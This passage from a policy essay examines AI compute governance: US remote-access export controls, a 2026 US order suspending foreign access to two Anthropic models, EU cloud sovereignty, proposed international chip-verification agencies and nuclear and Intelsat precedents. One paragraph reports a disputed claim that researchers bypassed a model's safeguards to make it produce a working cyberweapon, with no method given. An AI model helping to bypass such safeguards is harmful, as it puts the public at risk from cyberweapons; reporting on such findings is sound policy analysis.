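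A general system has been harder to agree on, even within Washington. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, the Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing structure in March 2026 and dropped it little more than a week later, after American AI companies objected. The August article also describes press reports of a narrower rule to stop Chinese companies from renting compute in Thailand and Singapore.

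The Bureau published a broader version in November, which took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries "a significant volume" of compute. Exporters that know of this use need a licence, and officials review applications case by case. The nationality of the ultimate parent company counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

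Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let any company in the middle tier buy each year without a licence. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that the operator has linked to work as one.

The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its operator needs a licence. Operators that did this before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face export restrictions. This gives Washington continuing influence over which customers a foreign company serves, which is closer to controlling the service than controlling a sale.

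Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the Bureau thinks that chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. No licence is needed if the recipient belongs to a company based in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider can therefore equip its Brazilian data centre more easily than a Brazilian provider can.

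The Bureau says it will monitor host countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Like the MATCH Act's treatment of countries that make chipmaking tools, this pressures other governments to enforce a policy they had no part in writing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its announcement. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

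There is evidence for the American worry. The Singapore company Megaspeed rents out compute from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites together, and Singapore has also investigated the company for possible false declarations. The case suggests that a host government can be willing to help with enforcement, at least where its own laws are at stake.

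### The shutdown of two AI models in June 2026

A user abroad can lose access to an AI model as well as to compute. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Because the company could not check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

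The department had used a type of letter that requires no public notice and tells a single company it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers and says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic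 had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The public could not easily judge the two accounts because, as Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the United States had no trusted process for evaluating such a claim.

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

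The controls treated allied governments no better than adversaries. On 14 June the European Commission asked Washington not to discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A day later its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). European businesses that relied on Fable 5 got no notice or hearing, and could only wait while Anthropic negotiated with the US government. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in an American court, but the controls ended a week later.

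The principle mattered more than the practical harm. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available, and a user could switch within hours. But the best alternatives were also American. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI during the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The June order did not affect anyone's compute, as European data centres kept running and their customers kept their rented chips. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the weights of such models usually stay on American servers, and foreign customers use them remotely. Even a European company with its own data centre would have lost access to Fable 5, though it could have run a model with downloadable weights instead.

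| | Chips the user owns | Rented compute | A model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end access | Nobody directly, but new chips and repairs may need a licence | The cloud provider | The developer |
| How quickly | Over months or years | The same day | The same day |
| What the user keeps | The chips | Its own data and models, if it has copies | Its own data |
| US control in late 2026 | Export licences for some countries and users | Licences for chips in data centres that serve certain companies | No general rule, only orders to single companies |

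### How states could set the conditions together

The simplest joint measure would be for participating governments to require the same customer checks. Every large cloud provider would have to verify each customer's identity and ownership, and record how much compute the customer rents. This would stop a buyer who fails the checks in one country from going to a laxer provider in another. It could also catch a buyer who splits its order to stay below the threshold. For example, four unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without exceeding 12 million TPP, and none of them would know the total was 2,800 unless they or their governments compared records.

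No international system of customer checks exists for AI compute, but a similar one exists for banks. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members, sets standards for how banks identify their customers, and its members assess each other's compliance. National authorities enforce the standards. The body lists countries with serious weaknesses, which can make it more expensive for them to bank with the rest of the world, so most governments follow standards they have no vote on. Common checks on cloud customers could easily develop the same way. They would be fairer than the present rules if the standard were public and applied to American providers too, but countries would still need a separate agreement on which customers to refuse.

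Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's certification of a data centre's security. A data centre that Japan had approved could then receive American chips without a second inspection. The American authorisation of 2024 is similar in form, but only Washington certifies the data centre. Rasser proposes a route to mutual recognition with allies, but for security reviews of AI models rather than data centres.

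About 30 states already recognise each other's security certificates for IT products under the Common Criteria arrangement. In 2014 its members limited general recognition to fairly basic levels of testing, which suggests that states trust each other's inspectors less as the stakes rise. The stakes would be high for a data centre with tens of thousands of advanced chips, so mutual recognition might work first among a few close allies.

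Host-state consent would give the country where a data centre stands a say over its customers. Washington would need Brazil's agreement, for example, before ordering a data centre there to drop a customer. Today the host gives assurances to Washington and receives no promise in return.

The effect of joint control depends on whether both governments must agree to grant access or to cut it off. Suppose that each government, independently of the other, would wrongly cut off 10% of harmless customers and fail to recognise 10% of dangerous ones. If Washington decides alone, 10% of harmless customers lose access and 10% of dangerous customers keep it. If both governments must agree to grant access, 19% of harmless customers lose it. If both must agree to cut a customer off, only 1% of harmless customers lose access, but 19% of dangerous customers keep it.

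A time limit on suspensions could reduce that drawback. Washington could suspend a customer at once but would need the host's agreement to continue after, say, two weeks. The host would not have to act quickly on intelligence it had not seen, and Washington would have to share enough of that intelligence to persuade the host. The United States would give up some of its power to act alone, and it has little reason to do that while its companies hold most of the compute.

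A customer could also have a right to appeal. The most useful precedent comes from the UN Security Council's sanctions on people it links to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Since 2009, anyone under these sanctions has been able to ask an independent ombudsperson to review the case. If the ombudsperson recommends lifting the sanctions, they end after 60 days unless the sanctions committee agrees unanimously to keep them or one of its members refers the case to the Security Council. Inaction therefore favours the person who appealed, and the rule works in a body whose strongest members have vetoes.

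No similar review exists for compute. One for cloud customers would need to be much faster, because a company that rents its compute might not survive 60 days without it. A customer can ask its provider to reconsider, but the provider cannot lift a government order. The customer can also sue in the United States, but court review of export controls there is limited.

### Europe's own cloud

European governments have mostly responded to this dependence by trying to build their own capacity. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Fable 5 order, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce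 Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). After the June shutdown, Virkkunen called for the act to be adopted quickly. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve it.

The proposal favours European suppliers only modestly. "European added value" would count for 15 of 120 points when public bodies compare bids for innovative cloud and AI services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. An American provider could make up the difference with a better or cheaper service. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, criticises the proposal for relying on "sovereignty" without defining it, and reports that American providers already object to the proposal. A loose definition could let an American company's European subsidiary qualify, even though it might still have to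 obey an order like the one in June.

Tripling Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years means growth of 17% to 25% a year. This would ease the shortage of data-centre and cloud capacity that Taylor Wessing (2026) describes, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power demand of the leading AI sites had been doubling every year. That figure covers only the largest sites in the world, so it is not directly comparable with growth across all of Europe's data centres. Even so, Europe would probably continue to rent much of its most advanced compute from American companies.

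A European-owned cloud would protect its users from a same-day cut-off of compute, because the owner would keep its chips whatever Washington decided. But Europe would still buy most of those chips from Nvidia, and new ones could need an American licence. The November rule also applies to data centres in Frankfurt as well as Malaysia, so a German provider that wanted to serve Chinese companies above the threshold would have to ask Washington for permission. European computing capacity would not have kept Fable 5 available, because only Anthropic holds its weights.

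For these reasons European capacity cannot fully replace joint conditions, although it could make them easier to win. A government whose hospitals and ministries can move to a local provider has less to fear from refusing American terms, and so has more influence over them. Buyers elsewhere, such as a Brazilian company, would also have one more place to rent compute, unless European governments adopted the American list of customers to refuse.

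## Proposals for an international agency that inspects and certifies

Wassenaar's members agree on control lists, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their licences, but no international body checks where AI chips are or what they compute. Most proposals to create one are modelled on the oversight of nuclear energy. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's cofounders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human ability (Klein and Patrick, 2024). The Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed similar ideas that year.

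The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, inspections and measurements, together called safeguards, to check whether states are keeping their nuclear commitments. A separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), forbids its members to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect it there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

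### From registering a chip to refusing one

The main proposals follow the same steps, starting at the factory. The foundry would give each advanced chip a unique identity, and every later holder would report to a common register when it sells, moves or destroys the chip. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. Only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so the register would exclude almost all the chips in phones and cars. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be held responsible, which gives each seller a reason to vet the next buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such a register with identity checks on buyers and limits on how many chips factories may make.

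Governments would then declare the data centres that hold the chips. Belfield would have inspectors concentrate on the largest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. It sets a much lower threshold, requiring any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Members would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at about 760 H100s, 47 times as many.

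Inspectors would compare the declarations with what they find. Belfield would begin with light checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then add remote monitoring, and only later send people to examine randomly chosen racks. Scher and colleagues want continuous on-site checks using inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and would let the technical staff rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. A member that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's governing council approved, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

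The agency would also judge how well each state regulates its own industry. In Belfield's version, a compliant state requires its AI companies to give notice of very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centres and submit new models to independent tests. Only states that met the standard could buy advanced chips in bulk. This could put pressure even on a country that already had many chips, because chips fall behind the best within a few years and companies must keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

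Under Belfield's proposal, suppliers would stop selling to a state that broke the rules until it complied again. Scher and colleagues propose a council that could call for sanctions or demand that a state give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a facility was being used to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters.

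### Who would decide

Belfield's chip agreement needs the active participation of only the five places whose firms dominate the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield sees an advantage in including China, since countries in the same agency would be less likely to undercut each other's safety rules. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of spying. Chinese developers would then face an agency in which their government had no seat.

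In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a government enforces the agreed standards and leave that government to inspect its own companies. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states or to buy goods from them that depended on AI. Belfield notes that the proposal is modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets, because foreign inspectors would not enter their data centres, but everyone else would have to trust the national regulator.

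Aviation also shows that countries can share a standard without agreeing on who judges compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits its members, but the American regulator makes its own judgement about whether foreign authorities meet the international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States for more than two years. An AI agency would need the sole right to certify. Otherwise, each country that supplies chips could make its own judgements and restrict access in the same way.

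Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", on the Institute for Law & AI website, adds an explicit promise to buyers. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them. O'Keefe told Lawfare that the idea adapts Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. The United States and its democratic allies would set the terms at first, because they lead in AI and its supply chain.

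The promised benefit might be access to AI models instead of chips. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS suggested to CyberScoop that countries joining such a regime could get easier access to very capable models for peaceful uses such as science. This would be cheaper for a poor country than building data centres. However, the shutdown of Fable 5 showed that Washington could end that access within a day.

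Scher and colleagues give the decisions to the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that would act only by consensus. Each could veto any decision of the technical staff. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, on site, every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so a Brazilian company would need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model. Other members could recommend changes to the treaty, but an amendment would take effect for everyone once the Council agreed on it.

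| | What the agency judges | Who would decide | What a compliant state can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | States' regulation and the largest data centres | Probably the United States and its allies | Permission to import chips |
| Trager and colleagues | States' regulation | Member states, through a common organisation | Continued trade with members |
| O'Keefe | States' regulation | The United States and its allies at first | A promised share of AI's benefits |
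| Scher and colleagues | Training runs, clusters and chip transfers | The United States and China, each with a veto | A presumption that chip purchases will go ahead |

The rules for challenge inspections in this last version favour its two leaders. Because the Council must agree, the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Shenzhen, but neither Brazil nor the Netherlands could block one at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it. Governments have apparently never requested one, so a fairer rule may still do little in practice. Scher and colleagues partly make up for these vetoes with a separate provision under which the United States and China verify compliance through their own intelligence services and receive everything the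 technical staff collect.

They defend the concentration of power on practical grounds, arguing that no agreement could work without both the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect to add states with particular leverage over AI. Their purpose is to prevent human extinction, and readers who share their estimate of that danger may accept a two-country Council. As a way to reduce American dominance, the draft offers China a veto but most other countries very little. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably accept inspections without being a member, as it does in nuclear matters.

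The draft also assumes that two rivals will limit themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. American, Chinese and other researchers are still looking for narrower agreements. For example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries might check shared safety commitments.

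### What inspectors could measure

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that inspectors can track uranium but not software, which has no physical substance. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model, but that training one takes large, expensive sites, as uranium enrichment does. The reply is sound, but it shows only that inspectors could tell whether a site exists and roughly how big it is.

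Those are also the things that inspectors can measure best. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and counts site inspections and basic power monitoring among those that are ready. Inspectors could use power as a rough check on the number of chips an owner declares. xAI's Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a site drawing 30 megawatts might hold about 20,000 similar chips. If its owner had declared 5,000, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. But climate simulations and other scientific computing also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would cause false alarms.

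Registers and location checks could follow soon. To check a location, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 50 milliseconds. A fast answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

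Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Software that looks at power use, network traffic and activity on each chip has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, it would produce many false alarms. If a cloud provider ran 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software labelled 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 others. Fewer than three in ten of its alarms would be correct. Researchers measured the accuracy with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested it on users who try to hide what they are doing.

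A treaty that limits training would need more than this, since inspectors would have to know how many operations went into training a model. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them to mislead an inspector. Researchers have also proposed that developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. An inspector could then rerun a few parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the resulting weights match the saved ones. Ansari classes both methods as needing research and development.

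Secure counters might not be in enough chips before governments lose the leverage to require them. Ansari cites estimates that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, with four more years before enough chips have them. If work started in 2026, enough chips would have them sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments could insist on the counters because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari's rough guess is that this concentration could weaken enough to end their leverage between 2032 and 2036. The IAEA also started slowly, with research reactors and small power plants, and its members agreed on its standard model for comprehensive inspections about 13 years after it opened.

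A limit on operations also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 4 × 10²³, well below the threshold of their ban. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and better chips, and monitor some of the researchers. Nuclear inspection is a poor model for this monitoring, because an inspector who interviews scientists about their ideas needs far more trust than one who counts machines.

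### Controls built into the chip

Designers could make chips enforce some of these rules themselves. A chip might need a new digital licence every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Other designs would limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would make the chips less useful for training large models. Belfield values such features because a supplier could withdraw the licence from smuggled chips.

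The buyer would be right to worry about who issues the licence, because if its chips needed regular permission from Washington, they would be as easy to cut off as a rented cloud account. Beijing already shares this worry. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden controls, after American legislators proposed compulsory location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such controls.

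Ansari calls the objection political rather than technical and doubts that importing states would accept remote disablement. The IAEA can inspect reactors but cannot switch them off. One suggested remedy is to divide the licensing power among several governments, and its effect depends on how many of them must sign each renewal. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a renewal needs all five, any one of them can stop the chip, so the owner is worse off than with a single licensor. If it needs three, Washington could stop the chip only by persuading two others to refuse.

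Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to make it harder for either to leave the agreement. This would give each country leverage over the other, but a third country without a switch would gain nothing from it.

Divided keys do not help if the maker has added a secret control. Buyers could insist on open designs for the security parts and have their own engineers take apart a random sample of chips. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and Ansari considers tampering in design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it could affect a whole production run. Buyers would accept location checks more easily than an off-switch, as long as the agency ran the servers and a failed check led to a visit rather than a shutdown.

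### The nuclear record

The first attempt at international control of a technology on this scale failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

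Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban and destroy their bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

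Chip proposals raise the same dispute about who acts first. In Belfield's plan, the suppliers first tighten their existing controls through registers, audits and features built into the chips, then link them to the agency. Buyers would open their data centres before receiving any binding promise. India could reasonably ask for a binding promise first, and the United States would reasonably fear selling chips to a country that later refused inspection. Smaller exchanges might avoid the deadlock, for example if suppliers dropped licence requirements for each data centre as soon as inspectors had access to it.

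The IAEA, founded in 1957, shares power better than its critics sometimes admit. Its Board of Governors has 35 members from every region and decides most questions by a simple majority, with no vetoes. The countries with the most advanced nuclear industries are guaranteed seats. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, China alone could have blocked such a finding.

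But the Board cannot do much about a breach. It can report a country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote, and the United States followed nine days later. Neither had the Council's authorisation. An AI agency could likewise judge breaches fairly and still leave the response to whichever states were best able to act without it.

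The NPT, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection, while the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith and do not have to accept inspection. In return, all members are entitled to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The treaty now has 191 members, so most governments evidently thought these terms worth accepting.

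West Germany and Japan bargained before accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare their competitors, and in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. Equal inspection of AI would be a larger concession for the United States, because most of the world's AI compute is there and the agency would do most of its work there. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and AI companies would probably do the same.

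The promise to share nuclear technology has been weaker than the promise to inspect its use. Suppliers decide on nuclear exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and works by consensus. Its guidelines set conditions for a sale, which since 1992 have normally included inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities, but meeting them does not give a country the right to buy. In the 1990s the United States persuaded China and other suppliers to withhold nuclear technology from Iran, although the IAEA had reported no Iranian violation. Iran later admitted to undeclared nuclear work, which showed that the United States had good reasons for its suspicion.

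Suppliers have also bent the conditions for a country they favoured. India never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The suppliers created their group in response. Three decades later the United States wanted a closer partnership with India and asked the group to exempt India from its conditions. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but the group agreed in September 2008. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept its military ones closed and gained access to foreign reactors and fuel.

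Supporters of the exemption could point out that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, received no exemption, but China built more reactors there anyway, arguing that an older agreement covered them. It was hard for other suppliers to claim that the rule applied to everyone after the largest supplier had won an exception for its partner.

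An exception for chips would be easier to arrange, because Washington would need to persuade only a few suppliers instead of more than 40. Belfield expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access while they lack strong AI regulation. Both have already negotiated large purchases directly with the Trump administration and would probably try to do so again before accepting an agency's verdict.

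### When a certificate would shift power

An international agency would take power from Washington only if its certificate obliged suppliers to sell, or at least made it hard for them to refuse. Belfield's proposed chip agreement follows the NPT in forbidding sales to states that fail inspection, but it does not require sales to states that pass, so the US Commerce Department could still refuse a certified buyer.

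The buyer would then have to satisfy both the agency and Washington. If the agency had a 0.8 chance of certifying the buyer's government, and Washington independently had a 0.8 chance of granting a licence, the buyer's chance of getting chips would be 0.64, compared with 0.8 under Washington alone. If Washington had promised to license every certified buyer, the chance would return to 0.8 and the agency would make the decision. The buyer would be no more likely to get its chips than under Washington alone, but it would know the standard in advance and could contest the result before a body on which its own government might have a vote.

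Scher and colleagues come a little closer to an obligation, because their draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. But this presumption applies only to the technical staff, and the United States or China can veto the staff's decisions. The draft forbids unauthorised sales but does not require members to make the sales that are authorised. There is no presumption of approval for chipmaking tools, which could supply a country with chips for many years, and each transfer requires the Council's consensus.

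Proponents answer that states would join to get access to chips. Belfield argues that governments will accept regulation and inspection to keep buying the latest chips, and that even a strict regime would offer China a way back to the market, which the present controls do not. Scher and colleagues likewise count permission to own chips as an incentive to sign. The nuclear bargain partly supports this argument. CNAS (2024) points out that 32 countries operate nuclear plants while only nine have nuclear weapons, even though nuclear suppliers never accepted a duty to sell.

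Nuclear buyers usually have a choice of suppliers. A country that the United States refuses can ask Russia, France or South Korea for a reactor. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list, compared with one to three companies at many steps in the chip supply chain. Belfield argues that this concentration would make controls on chips easier to enforce. It also means that buyers would need a firmer promise of supply, because a certified state that Washington refused would have no other supplier.

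The incentive argument therefore works only if states believe that the certificate will bring chips. The certificate's value would also vary a great deal between countries. Japan and the Netherlands can already buy advanced chips freely, so they would mainly gain confidence that other countries were following the same rules. Brazil has more to gain, because Washington now requires licences for exports there. If certification removed that requirement, Brazil would have a strong reason to join and follow the rules. Otherwise, it would be opening its data centres to inspectors while still needing licences from the Commerce Department.

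Suppliers with an obligation to sell could still keep the right to object to a particular buyer. They would have to show their evidence to a panel of the agency, and the objection would lapse after a month unless the panel upheld it. The IAEA has a different safeguard against arbitrary refusals. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose normal supply has failed. The Director General applies criteria that the Board fixed in advance, so no single supplier can block a sale. The reserve would fill only about one large reactor. Chips would be harder to store because they go out of date so quickly, so an agency could instead hold a right to buy a small share of each year's production.

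Washington would give up a good deal under either arrangement, including the freedom to use chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks. It would gain inspectors in countries where it now depends on exporters' reports and on threats against governments that tolerate smuggling. Better information about where chips end up would be useful because smugglers have taken so many into China, but the United States could get much of that information from a register alone, without promising to sell chips to anyone.

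## Joint ownership of computing power

Even if an agency certified a state, suppliers could refuse to sell it chips. Under joint ownership, states would buy the chips together. Each would pay for a share of a data centre, vote on how to run it and receive part of its capacity. Suppose five governments own a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and Brazil has paid for 10% of it. Brazilian researchers can use 10,000 chips without US officials judging their application.

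A share is only a legal claim, however, and the chips are under some government's jurisdiction. If the data centre is in Texas, the US government can order its operator to disconnect Brazil. The other owners might vote to reallocate Brazil's capacity, and suppliers might refuse to sell new chips when the old ones go out of date. A share's protection therefore depends on where the machines are, who manages them and which decisions need Brazil's consent. Governments that jointly owned satellites, uranium plants and physics laboratories have settled these questions in very different ways.

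### Intelsat and the shrinking American vote

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to build and own a global system of communications satellites. The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member a share in proportion to its contribution and the same percentage of the votes. The members expected to spend $200 million. The United States had 61% of the shares, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could receive up to 17% in total, taken proportionally from the existing members' shares, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

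On ordinary matters a simple majority was enough, so the United States could decide alone. But on 14 matters listed in the treaty, including the type of satellite, the budget and the rates for using the system, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. The United States then had to win 12.5 of the 39 points that the other members held. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members could not settle the main decisions about the first satellites within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries held together. Britain, with 8.4 points, could not supply it alone.

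*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, reports that Intelsat's members in fact made most decisions unanimously. The American advantage was probably greatest in management, because Comsat, a private company that Congress created in 1962, held the American share and ran the system for its first 15 years.

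Intelsat's members received satellite capacity, a return on their investment and free use of inventions made under its contracts to build the system. The treaty excluded inventions related to rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads. The United States could therefore share the satellites without sharing the technology it most wanted to protect.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the treaty was temporary. It obliged the United States to convene a conference on a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and reduced American power considerably. The new agreement allotted votes according to each member's use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40%. The other governors on the board divided any excess equally. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces these rules in *Article IX*.

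The cap alone would have left the United States with a veto, because important decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes and the other members had only 60%. The agreement removed the veto by also allowing a decision to pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of voting shares. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States and two allies. Small countries could also form groups of five or more and claim up to five seats between them, however little they had invested.

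Forethought argues that the United States deliberately gave up later influence for speed and early control. The country wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that reached developing countries before the Soviet Union did. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. But the United States also needed other countries' cooperation, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end, whereas an AI data centre in Texas needs nothing comparable from Brazil or France once its chips have arrived.

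Intelsat's members kept it going as long as the richest of them found it useful. After regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took its business and the Cold War ended, the members privatised it in 2001. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, still protects the orbital positions and radio frequencies that members hold in common, according to its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026).

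### Urenco and the theft of its designs

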